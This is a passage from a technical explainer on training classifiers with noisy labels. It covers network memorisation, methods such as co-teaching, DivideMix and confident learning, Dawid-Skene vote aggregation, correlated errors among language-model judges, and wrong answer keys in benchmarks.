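The uncorrected classifier beat the leaderboard on CIFAR-100N and on four of the five CIFAR-10N label sets. Much of this advantage came from DINOv2, since the same recipe fell well behind ProMix when its features were learned from the CIFAR images alone. Noise still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100N by almost ten points, and robust losses did little to help. On the same features, absolute error scored 82.6% on CIFAR-100N, slightly below cross-entropy, and the largest gain on the worst CIFAR-10N labels was about one point. Training the whole network on those worst labels,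 in a test with a smaller version of DINOv2, cut accuracy from 91.1% to 67.4%.

The theory doesn't fully explain this success. It applies to a learner that minimises disagreements with the noisy labels and whose class contains the best rule for them, whereas the experiments used logistic regression. Patrini and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even mild random label flips can leave linear models little better than guessing. Good features evidently prevented this on CIFAR-N.

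The lower bound also describes the worst case for a learner that has no information about the noise except its strength, and the argument fails if the learner has more. Patrini and colleagues relabelled 60% of cats as dogs and 60% of dogs as cats, and also mislabelled 60% of trucks, birds and deer, so the majority label was wrong for five of the ten classes. The relative signal strength is zero in this case, and a learner that ignores the noise should be right about half the time, close to the 53.6% that uncorrected training achieved. Forward correction with the true matrix reached 87.6% from the same labels.

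## What do neural networks do with wrong labels?

A large neural network trained from scratch has much more capacity to memorise individual labels than a linear classifier on ready-made features, like the one Zhu and colleagues fitted. The network passes each image through layers of adjustable weights, often with more weights than there are training examples, and with enough training it can reproduce every label in the set, right or wrong. But it usually learns the true pattern before it memorises the errors, and many methods for training networks on noisy labels exploit that delay.

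### Three early experiments

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random choice among its ten classes. Although the new labels had no relation to the images, a network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images, with unchanged settings and only modestly longer training. On new images it scored 9.8%, which is no better than guessing. When trained with the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images and scored 85.8% on new ones. On ImageNet, a larger network reproduced 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

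Networks that can fit any labels on the whole training set are a problem for the theory of sample sizes. The usual bounds grow with the VC dimension, which for such networks is too large for the bounds to guarantee anything. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the error on new images rose steadily with the noise. The networks had evidently learned the pattern that remained and memorised the labels that didn't fit it.

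Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, studied the order in which networks fit their training labels. They randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels and tracked accuracy on held-back images. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it fitted the rest. They also trained a network 100 times from different starting weights, each time for a single pass through the data. On real data, the network got some images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. How often the network was right varied much less between images when the data was random, so the easy real images presumably follow patterns that many images share. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most effective of the standard techniques at slowing memorisation without hurting accuracy on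 real data.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept every correct label and added wrong ones. With 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one, a network still recognised 91% of handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85% with ten for each.

The first figure is less surprising given that the correct label is still the most common one. A hundred random labels spread over ten classes include about ten correct ones, so with its original label, a digit has on average 11 correct labels and 10 of each wrong kind. Rolnick and colleagues also mostly reused the same images with conflicting labels, which no network can memorise in full, but the results were almost identical in a smaller check where the noisy examples were different images.

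The number of correct labels mattered more than their share of the total. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when random ones outnumbered them ten to one, and 10,000 at fifty to one. Zhang and colleagues had replaced correct labels, which reduces their number as well as their share and so does more damage than adding wrong labels while keeping all the correct ones. Concentrating the wrong labels on particular classes did little harm until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one.

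Later work found that networks do more than memorize when they fit random labels. According to *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), the weights come to align with the main directions in which the images vary, which can help if the network later trains on real labels.

### Why the true pattern comes first

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that the same order of events happens in a linear classifier with many features, so depth isn't the cause.

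Suppose 100 mushrooms each have an informative smell and a unique scar, and the teacher has mislabelled 20 of them. The learner gives smell and each scar a weight of zero, then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the cross-entropy. At each step, each example shifts the weights of its own features in favour of its label by an amount proportional to 1 − u, where u is the probability the model currently gives to that label.

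1. At the start u is ½ for every example. The 80 correct labels pull the smell weight in the right direction and the 20 wrong ones pull it back, for a net force of (80 − 20) × ½ = 30. Only one mushroom pulls on each scar, with a force of ½, so the smell weight grows 60 times as fast.
2. As the model comes to rely on smell, the correct labels become probable and their pull fades, while the pull of the wrong labels grows. When the model is 80% confident in what smell indicates, the correct labels pull with 80 × 0.2 = 16 and the wrong ones with 20 × 0.8 = 16. The smell weight stops growing.
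3. The scars now matter. A mislabelled mushroom pulls on its own scar with a force of 0.8, four times as hard as a correctly labelled one. Eventually the scar outweighs the smell and the model reproduces the wrong label.

Liu and colleagues observed the same sequence in a deep network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped at random. The network first predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, then gradually switched to the wrong labels.

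*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a two-layer nonlinear network trained on noisy labels can learn in two stages. The training images are artificial. Each has one patch that reveals its class and one patch of random background, and less than half of each of the two classes is mislabelled. By the end of the first stage, the network predicts the true class of every training image, including the mislabelled ones. In the second stage, the training loss approaches zero, and the network memorises a constant fraction of the wrong labels by using the images' backgrounds. Its error rate on new images is then at least half the smaller of the two classes' mislabelling rates, so at least 10% if a fifth of each class is mislabelled. Without label noise, the same network can fit all its training data and keep a small error on new images.

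The proof requires images with very many pixels relative to the number of examples, and a particular balance between the strength of the class patch and the background. It doesn't cover errors that depend on the object.

### When memorising does little harm

The learner in the mushroom example reproduces all 20 wrong labels but makes no mistakes on new mushrooms. None of the new mushrooms has the old scars, so it classifies them by smell. This is *benign overfitting*, in which a learner fits all the training labels perfectly, including the wrong ones, with little damage elsewhere. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats the existence of such fits as the central puzzle about how these methods generalise.

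Whether memorising wrong labels does harm depends on what the learner ties them to. A nearest-neighbour rule, for example, passes each wrong label on to new objects nearby. Similarly, the two-stage theorem assumes that new images reuse slightly altered backgrounds from the training set, to imitate real features that recur but have no bearing on the class. A background that the network has tied to a wrong label therefore misleads it again on new images, and the 10% error floor depends on this reuse.

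Deep networks seem to fall between these cases. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes evidence that they can store wrong labels in their last layers while the earlier layers keep general features that the noise hardly affects. On photographs, however, memorising wrong labels usually lowers test accuracy substantially. Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 at a noise rate of 40% in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*. With random errors, its accuracy on correctly labelled test images fell from a peak of 87.9% to 71.3% by the end of training. With errors that depended on the image, it fell from 82.7% to 54.5%.

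### Methods that use the delay

The simplest remedy is *early stopping*, which ends training before the network memorises many of the wrong labels. Nobody can calculate the right moment in advance, so practitioners track accuracy on held-back examples, which is still a fair guide if those examples' labels are flipped at random. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a network learned to recognise nine kinds of tissue from labels with 50% random noise. Its accuracy peaked at 93.8% but fell to an average of 52.3% over the last five passes through the data. Early stopping alone, at the point where accuracy on noisy held-back images was highest, gave 93.0%.

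Stopping early also means the network misses patterns that take longer to learn. Other methods keep training the network but change the labels or examples it trains on.

*Co-teaching*, from 2018, trains two networks side by side on examples with a small loss, on the theory that a network early in training assigns low probability to wrong labels. At a noise rate of 25%, each network selects the 96 examples with the smallest loss from a batch of 128, and the other network trains on them. The exchange makes each network less likely to keep reinforcing its own mistakes. The two-stage theorem supports this kind of selection because, under its assumptions, every correct label has a loss of at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 (the loss at a probability of ½) at the end of the first stage, and every wrong label has a loss of at least ln 2.

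Discarding examples with suspect labels wastes their images. *DivideMix*, from 2020, fits two bell curves to the losses and estimates the probability that each example belongs to the low-loss group. It treats examples unlikely to belong to that group as unlabelled and uses the networks' own predictions as their provisional labels. Unlike co-teaching, it doesn't require the noise rate as an input.

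*Label correction* replaces a suspect label with the model's prediction, or with a weighted average of the two. Liu and colleagues get a similar effect by changing the loss instead of the labels. Their method records the network's past predictions and adds a term that lowers the loss when current predictions agree with them. Past predictions for a mislabelled image usually favour the true class, so the new term counteracts the gradient from the wrong label. The term also keeps pushing the network towards the correct class on correctly labelled images after the gradient from the ordinary loss has become small.

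### Hard examples look like wrong ones

A label's loss measures only how improbable the label is under the model. Suppose a rare poisonous mushroom smells pleasant, and a network early in training has learned only that foul-smelling mushrooms are poisonous, so it gives this one a 10% chance of being poisonous. The loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.3 for the correct label and −ln 0.9 = 0.1 for the wrong label, "edible". Small-loss selection would discard the mushroom if the teacher labeled it correctly and keep it if the teacher labeled it incorrectly.

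Ma and colleagues saw this happen with photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, one of them much larger than the others. At a noise rate of 20%, co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled images of the largest class. But it discarded every correctly labelled image of two small classes early in training and ended with zero accuracy on both.

Even when selection keeps mostly correct labels, it favours easy examples. Liu and colleagues point out that the network already predicts these examples well, so they produce small gradients and learning slows down. The selected set may also be too narrow for the network to generalise well to new images.

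Wrong labels can also become easy to learn. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded images with blur, frost and other effects, had several classifiers label them, and kept the label from one randomly chosen classifier for each image. They built 90 sets of labels this way and tested training methods on some of the CIFAR-10 sets. For comparison, they used an older benchmark in which imperfect classifiers labelled undamaged images. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images after training on undamaged images with each set of labels.

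| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Plain training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Imperfect classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Moderate pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Moderate glass blur | 64.6% | 41.2% | 21.4% | 29.9% |

At nearly the same noise rate, co-teaching beat plain training by 2.5 points with one source of label errors and trailed it by almost 16 with another. Islam and colleagues trace the failure to "attractor" classes. Pixel noise raised the share of images labelled "frog" by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label were frogs. They suggest that such labels are easy to fit because they are plausible for the damaged images. That can't be the whole explanation, because co-teaching did equally badly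 with damaged and undamaged training images (44.7% and 44.9%). The concentration of errors on one class may be enough to cause the failure. The DivideMix results are harder to interpret, since it trailed plain training by more than ten points even at low noise rates.

### Simulated errors and real ones

These failures don't necessarily carry over to human mistakes. Islam and colleagues compared their labels with CIFAR-10H, a record of how people disagree about the same photographs. The labels closest to human disagreement came from mild weather effects and mild digital distortions, such as changed brightness. With mild frost, co-teaching still helped a little. The settings where it collapsed produced labels much further from human disagreement, although the older benchmark's labels were further still at a similar noise rate.

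Ma and colleagues compared ten methods on medical images with simulated and real label errors. The table shows some of their results. In every case shown, training was stopped based on held-back labels that were also noisy. The last column shows symmetric cross-entropy, one of the robust losses.

| Images and labels | Plain training | Co-teaching | DivideMix | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, 50% random noise | 93.0% | 87.7% | 90.2% | 94.3% |
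| Tissue, 50% image-dependent noise | 76.3% | 89.6% | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Skin lesions, 20% image-dependent noise | 80.6% | 74.0% | 72.4% | 82.5% |
| Eyes (DRTiD), real labels | 59.4% | 36.9% | 52.7% | 55.1% |
| Eyes (Kaggle DR+), real labels | 67.2% | 62.8% | 67.4% | 65.5% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), real labels | 34.3% | 35.8% | 33.6% | 38.2% |

Selection helped greatly on the tissue images with image-dependent noise, but that noise is only partly realistic. A classifier's predictions determined which wrong label an image received, but the chance of receiving one was drawn at random, so difficult images were no more likely than easy ones to be mislabelled.

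In DRTiD, community health workers graded the training photographs for diabetic eye disease, and experts agreed on the correct grades. Plain training with early stopping beat all ten methods on this dataset, and Co-teaching failed completely on the last two of the five severity grades. However, the dataset has only 1,600 training images and the grades are unevenly represented, so it isn't a clean test of human error. The CheXpert labels are only indirectly human, because a program extracted them from radiologists' reports.

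Class imbalance evidently explains part of the problem. When Ma and colleagues made the largest tissue class 100 times as common as the smallest, co-teaching beat plain training overall at 20% noise but did worse on the rare classes. They then modified DISC, which selects and corrects labels, by giving each class its own selection threshold and adding two kinds of regularisation. Its accuracy rose from 44.3% to 58.2% on DRTiD and from 53.9% to 68.9% on Kaggle DR+.

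A small set of trusted labels can help more. Lin and colleagues use one to train a separate correction network alongside the classifier:

1. The classifier learns from the current corrected labels, while a second output learns to predict the original noisy ones.
2. The second output is applied to the trusted images, to simulate the labels that the noisy teacher would have given them.
3. The correction network learns to recover the true labels of the trusted images from these simulated labels and the classifier's internal features.
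4. It then corrects the noisy training labels. The method averages the result with earlier corrections and the original labels, using the weights that work best on trusted images kept aside for this purpose.

The cycle repeats every few passes through the data. With 5,000 trusted CIFAR-10 images and 40% image-dependent noise, final accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 54.5% for plain training. When 60% of the labels were changed to a similar class, accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 70.2%. In that case, the most common label for a class can be wrong, so early learning alone would not reveal the correct class, but the trusted images do.

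These comparisons somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because plain training didn't use the trusted labels and Lin and colleagues left out selection methods such as co-teaching. On the million clothing photographs with natural label errors, closed-loop correction reached 80.2% accuracy, against 69.2% for plain training and 79.4% for the best rival that also used trusted labels. In Patrini and colleagues' earlier test, training on the 50,000 carefully labelled images alone reached 75.2%, so the noisy labels probably helped. With only a tenth of the trusted images, closed-loop correction still reached 78.2%.

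## How do several labellers help, and how are wrong labels found?

Lin and colleagues' correction network needed a few thousand trusted labels. A common way to get such labels is to have several people label each object and take the majority answer. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With five labellers, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

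Shared mistakes reduce this gain. Suppose 10% of the mushrooms look so much like another species that every labeller gets them wrong, and each labeller also independently mislabels one in nine of the rest. Each labeller is still right 80% of the time, but a majority vote of three is right only 86.9% of the time, and adding more labellers cannot raise this above 90%. If every labeller mislabelled the same 20% of mushrooms, voting would not improve accuracy at all.

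Repeated labels also cost money that could pay for labels on new objects. By the earlier formula for comparing rules directly, cutting the noise rate from 20% to 10.4% roughly halves the number of mushrooms a learner needs, but each mushroom takes three labels. When the errors are random slips and mushrooms are plentiful, labelling more mushrooms once each is cheaper. But repeated labels also give evidence about the labellers.

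### Weighing the votes

A majority vote counts a careless labeller as much as a good one. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each labeller is without knowing the true labels. Their method gives each labeller a transition matrix, usually called a confusion table, and alternates between estimating these tables and estimating the true labels.

Suppose A, B and C each label the same 200 mushrooms, and the majority calls 100 of them poisonous, with the votes shown below. The votes for the other 100 follow the same pattern, with poisonous and edible swapped.

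| A | B | C | Mushrooms | Chance of being poisonous after one round | Chance once the estimates settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous | 47 | 99% | 99% |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Edible | 21 | 89% | 95% |
| Poisonous | Edible | Poisonous | 21 | 89% | 95% |
| Edible | Poisonous | Poisonous | 11 | 64% | 22% |

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Fill in the confusion tables as if the guess were right. Of the 100 mushrooms presumed poisonous, A called 89 poisonous and 11 edible, while B and C each called 79 poisonous and 21 edible. The rates for edible mushrooms are the same.
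3. Use the tables to re-estimate the true labels. For a poisonous mushroom, the votes in the last row have a probability of 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069. For an edible one, it is 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039. Half of all the mushrooms are presumed poisonous, so the chance that this one is poisonous is 0.069/(0.069 + 0.039) = 64%.
4. Return to step 2, now counting each mushroom in the last row as 0.64 of a poisonous one and 0.36 of an edible one.

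The 64% falls to 54% in the second round and to just under half in the third. The estimated accuracies settle at 95% for A and 70% each for B and C, so A's vote outweighs the other two combined. If those rates are correct, the majority vote is right for about 88.9% of the mushrooms and the weighted vote for about 95%.

Like the estimation of a transition matrix, the method needs three labels per object. With two classes, two labellers' votes give only three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns: two error rates for each labeller and the share of poisonous mushrooms. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used only two labellers, both language models, so it started the procedure from 400 human annotations.

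Step 3 multiplies the labellers' probabilities, which is correct only if their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, write this assumption as

P(votes | true label) = P(vote₁ | true label) × P(vote₂ | true label) × …

When it fails, the method can do worse than a single labeller. Suppose B and C are the same person under two names, right 70% of the time, while A works alone and is right 95% of the time. B and C always form the majority, and A disagrees with them on 32% of the mushrooms. The method therefore estimates that B and C are always right and that A is right 68% of the time, so only 70% of its labels are correct.

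All the information about the true label can lie in how much the judges agree. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case in which each judge votes "yes" half the time whatever the true label, but the judges tend to vote as a bloc on positive objects and split evenly on negative ones. A method that measures how lopsided the vote is becomes almost always right as the number of judges grows, while one that assumes the judges are independent learns nothing from any number of votes.

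Labellers also share errors because some objects are harder to label than others. A later method, GLAD, estimates a difficulty for each object and a single ability for each labeller. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that this simplicity prevents GLAD from representing a labeller who errs more often on one class than on another.

### Rules as labellers and unreliable teachers

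An expert can also write rules, such as "poisonous if it smells foul", that label some objects and leave the rest unlabelled. Snorkel, a system developed at Stanford, estimates each rule's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, much as Dawid and Skene did for human labellers. It combines the rules' outputs into a probability for each label, and a model trained on these probabilities can classify objects that no rule covers.

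The quality of rule-based labels varies widely. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) compiles 19 data sets with such labels. In one, 20 rules cover 99% of about 8,100 mushroom specimens, and 13% of those labels are wrong. Error rates in the other sets range from 3% to 50%. The most accurate labels, for a collection of text messages, cover only 40% of the messages.

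Sometimes each object has only one label and nobody can get a second. A search engine can treat clicks as labels, but it can't choose who clicks on what, and some clicks come from people promoting their own pages. *Good Learners for Evil Teachers* (Dekel and Shamir, 2009) presents a support vector machine for this situation. Training gives each example a weight that measures its influence on the boundary, and examples far on the correct side have a weight of zero. If teachers receive their objects at random, their examples should have similar average weights. A teacher who lies supplies many examples that contradict the boundary, which raises that teacher's average. The method therefore caps each teacher's average weight at the overall average plus a small allowance.

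Dekel and Shamir divided news articles among 100 simulated teachers and had between 5 and 40 of them flip every label. The capped version did at least as well as the ordinary one in all of these tests. With 40 teachers flipping labels, it removed about 80% of the extra error they caused on three of the six classification tasks. The argument relies on examples being assigned to teachers at random and on most of the data coming from honest teachers. In a harder test, where each teacher labelled a single topic, a variant of the method usually helped, but it had no advantage when more than 35% of the labels were false.

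### Language models as labellers

Language models now do much of the labelling that crowd workers used to do. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at a thirtieth of the cost. Extra models are cheap, so several can vote on each label.

Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when from different companies. Faults in the answer key may explain some of this, because when the key is wrong, models that give the right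 answer are counted as making the same error.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this costs. Nine models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority answer of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

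k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| Task | Majority of nine | Dawid–Skene | Best single model | Predicted for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
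| Likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better reply (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Finding the best model requires correct labels, so the table doesn't show how to replace the panel. It does show that more complex weighting recovers little of the loss. Kohli also tried weights that account for the correlations, which helped on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. Balasubramanian and colleagues report better results on three other tasks with their own method, which also accounts for dependence. Human panels did better in Kohli's comparison, where ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, though that estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

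Voting did more harm in a test of Colombian law, where the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5% (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026). At least one model was right on 98.4%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that no method of picking among the models' answers can succeed on a question that they all get wrong, so 98.4% is the ceiling for any such method. The majority fell far short of that ceiling because models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

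Choosing models from different companies might seem an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why it achieves little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time (p₁ = p₂ = 0.2), lowering the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint error only from 9.8% to 8.2%, because even independent models would both be wrong 4% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues saw the same drop in correlation when they paired models from different families and read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Joint error fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activations, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Choosing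 a more accurate second model usually matters more than choosing one from another company.

### When disagreement is information

Kohli counts a model's answer as wrong whenever it differs from the majority answer of 100 people, but at least 80 of them agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI pairs. In 2022 the linguist Barbara Plank objected to treating such disagreement as noise. People can read an ambiguous sentence in different ways, or differ about what is offensive, and a majority label hides this. Plank called such disagreement *human label variation* and argued that researchers should keep it in their data, models and evaluations.

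CIFAR-10H contains about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test photograph. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a label from one randomly chosen annotator is wrong 5.1% of the time. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that the most common label differs from the official one for only 0.8% of the photographs. This suggests that most of the disagreement over photographs of things like cats and lorries is ordinary error, which voting removes while losing little information. For sentence pairs, however, a large minority often disagrees with the most common label even with 100 votes.

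But a split vote alone doesn't show why the annotators disagreed. The annotators in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study later rejected some of their own answers, so some of the variation in language tasks is error too. Whether the spread of labels is worth learning depends on the target concept. The spread may be the correct answer if the question is how people read a sentence. But if 40% of collectors call a death cap edible, the mushroom is still poisonous, and the split describes only what the collectors believe.

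A learner can train on all the votes by weighting the loss for each label by its share of them. If 60% of people see a cat in a blurred photograph and 40% a dog, the cross-entropy is −0.6 ln u − 0.4 ln(1 − u), where u is the model's probability for "cat". This is lowest at u = 0.6, whereas training on the majority label alone would push u towards 1. Training on one randomly chosen vote per photograph has the same target on average, but each photograph gives a noisier signal. Joshua Peterson and colleagues, who collected CIFAR-10H, reported in 2019 that networks trained on all the votes performed better on unfamiliar image collections and deliberately manipulated images than networks trained on single labels. The drawback is that this method needs many votes per photograph. CIFAR-10H used half a million votes for only 10,000 photographs.

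### Confident learning

Most finished data sets have one label per object, and checking them all again would cost as much as labelling them did. Software can shorten the work by ranking the labels that are most likely to be wrong. *Confident learning*, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang developed, is among the best-known methods:

1. Split the data into, say, four parts. Train a model on three of them and apply it to the fourth, and rotate until every object has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it.
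2. For each class, take all the objects with that label and average the probability that the model gives the class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Assign each object to the class whose threshold it reaches. If it reaches several, choose the most probable of these classes, and if it reaches none, leave it out.
4. Cross-tabulate the assigned classes with the given labels, and scale the counts to match the total number of objects with each label. The result estimates how many labels of each kind are wrong.
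5. Review or remove the objects whose assigned class differs from their label.

Suppose the threshold is 90% for "edible" and 70% for "poisonous", because the model is generally less sure about poisonous mushrooms. A mushroom labelled "edible" with a 75% chance of being poisonous is a suspected error, but one labelled "poisonous" with an 80% chance of being edible isn't, because 80% is below the threshold for "edible". Suppose also that 900 mushrooms are labelled "edible", and that 810 of them reach the threshold for "edible", 30 reach the one for "poisonous" and 60 reach neither. The estimated number of wrong labels among the 900 is then 900 × 30/840, or about 32.

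George and colleagues show that most detectors combine the same four parts: a model, a *probe* that scores each label, a way of getting several scores, and a rule for merging them. Confident learning uses the model's confidence in the label as its probe and gets its scores from models trained on different parts of the data. Another detector takes the margin between the model's score for the given label and its highest score for any other label, and adds up this margin over every stage of a single training run.

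To compare detectors, George and colleagues trained about three million models on their 19 data sets. In most of these, correcting the 10% of labels that a detector rated least reliable worked better than correcting a random 10%. No detector was clearly the best, and a detector's success with random errors didn't predict its success with errors made by labelling rules. Detectors also tended to discard too many examples from small classes, the problem that Ma and colleagues had found with co-teaching.

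Automatically removing suspect examples was less reliable than correcting them. The user has to choose how many to remove, and this choice improved the final model only if it was based on a held-back set with correct labels. When the same faulty rules produced the held-back labels, those labels contained the same errors as the training labels, and removing nothing often appeared best. George and colleagues conclude that anyone with clean labels might do better to train on them directly. A detector that uses only the data also cannot distinguish a wrong label from a missing feature, so its list is only a starting point for a reviewer.

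### Errors that a model has memorised

Confident learning needs extra training runs because a network that has memorised wrong labels predicts them with confidence. Li and colleagues found a way to detect wrong labels directly from such a network, using the *gradient* of the loss on a single example. The gradient shows how each weight would have to change to make the example's label more probable. It shrinks almost to zero once the network has memorised the label, but the relative sizes of the changes to different weights remain. Li and colleagues isolate these relative sizes by dividing each of the gradient's absolute values by their sum.

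One method for finding wrong labels gives each example a pattern that combines its internal features with the correction for its label, then averages the patterns for each labelled class. Suppose a photograph of a cat has the label "dog". Its pattern combines the internal features of a cat with the correction for a dog, so it fits neither class well. The method finds the class other than "dog" whose average pattern is most similar, relabels the photograph with that class and recalculates the pattern. If the new pattern fits the new class better than the old pattern fitted "dog", the original label is a suspected error. The share of suspected errors is an estimate of the noise rate.

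Li and colleagues tested this on the worst human labels for CIFAR-10. In the sample they audited, 39.4% were wrong.

| Method of estimating the noise rate | After 2 passes through the data | After 40 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Network's prediction differs from the label | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| Most of the ten most similar examples have another label | 45.0% | 9.0% |
| Relabelling test | 38.8% | 28.9% |

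After two passes through the training data, the network has learned the true pattern but not yet the errors, and counting its disagreements with the labels works as well as the relabelling test. The test is useful for a finished network when no early copy was kept, although it then underestimates the number of errors. Over 11 sets of noisy labels, it flagged 74% as many labels as there were errors, and 94% of the flagged labels were wrong. Confident learning flagged 93% as many, but only 85% of those were wrong, and it took about 23 minutes instead of 14 seconds. Retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy by an average of 11.5 percentage points across 22 settings.

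The errors that remain are mostly those that people also find hardest. On CIFAR-100, the test caught 54% of wrong labels when the given and true classes came from different groups, but only 28% when the two classes were related. It was also much worse at separating right from wrong labels on text than on photographs.

### Wrong answers in test sets

Errors in a test set make a good model look worse than it is. In 2021 Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller audited ten widely used test sets and found that an average of 3.3% of the labels were wrong. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) repeats this figure and argues that when more than a fifth of the labels are wrong, the cause is probably the instructions given to the annotators rather than carelessness.

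Some later audits found much higher error rates. Guo drew on a project in which people re-annotated all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch, and 11.1% of the original labels are wrong by that standard. The figure is 15.7% by the standard of an earlier relabelling. The two projects agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images, so the measured error rate depends on who checks the labels.

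Wrong labels accumulate in benchmarks that keep only the examples current models fail on. All 66 classifiers in Guo's main group failed on 1,892 of the ImageNet images, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had wrong labels. By these figures, keeping only those images would retain about 21% of all the mislabelled images and less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark of this kind, has no correct label for 32% of the images it took from ImageNet. ImageNet-A was also filtered this way, but its makers then had people select clear images, and Guo found about 10% wrong labels in it, no more than in ImageNet itself.

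*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looks for wrong answer keys in seven language-model benchmarks, using 114 models' answers to about 21,000 questions. On a hard question, stronger models match a correct key more often than weaker ones do, so a key that they match less often is probably wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious keys, 95% were wrong according to GPT-5.4, which weighed the verdicts of several strong models. Because models both flagged and checked the keys, a mistake they all shared could be counted as a confirmed error in the key. Land and Bikel inspected cases by hand and traced the errors to automatic labelling rules, mistakes copied from older data sets, and questions with no single best answer.

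Human reviewers found even more errors in two collections of sentences translated into formal logic. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports faults in about 42% of the items checked, and correcting them raised the measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 percentage points. Error counts are much less certain when the labels record which of two replies a person preferred. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), one language model reviewed suspect labels in such a test set and marked 191 as errors, but two other models both agreed on only 38 of them.

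Wrong answer keys can change how models rank, because they don't always affect every model's score equally. Suppose 30 of 1,000 keys are wrong. One model answers 950 questions correctly, including all 30 with wrong keys, so it scores 920. Another answers 940 correctly, including 15 of the 30, and gives the same wrong answer as the key on the other 15. It loses 15 points and gains 15, so it scores 940 and ranks above the first.

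A model may agree with wrong labels because its training data contained the same mistakes. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2, a highly ranked model for scoring replies, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected, compared with 38% for similar models. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them, but its answers alone can't show which.

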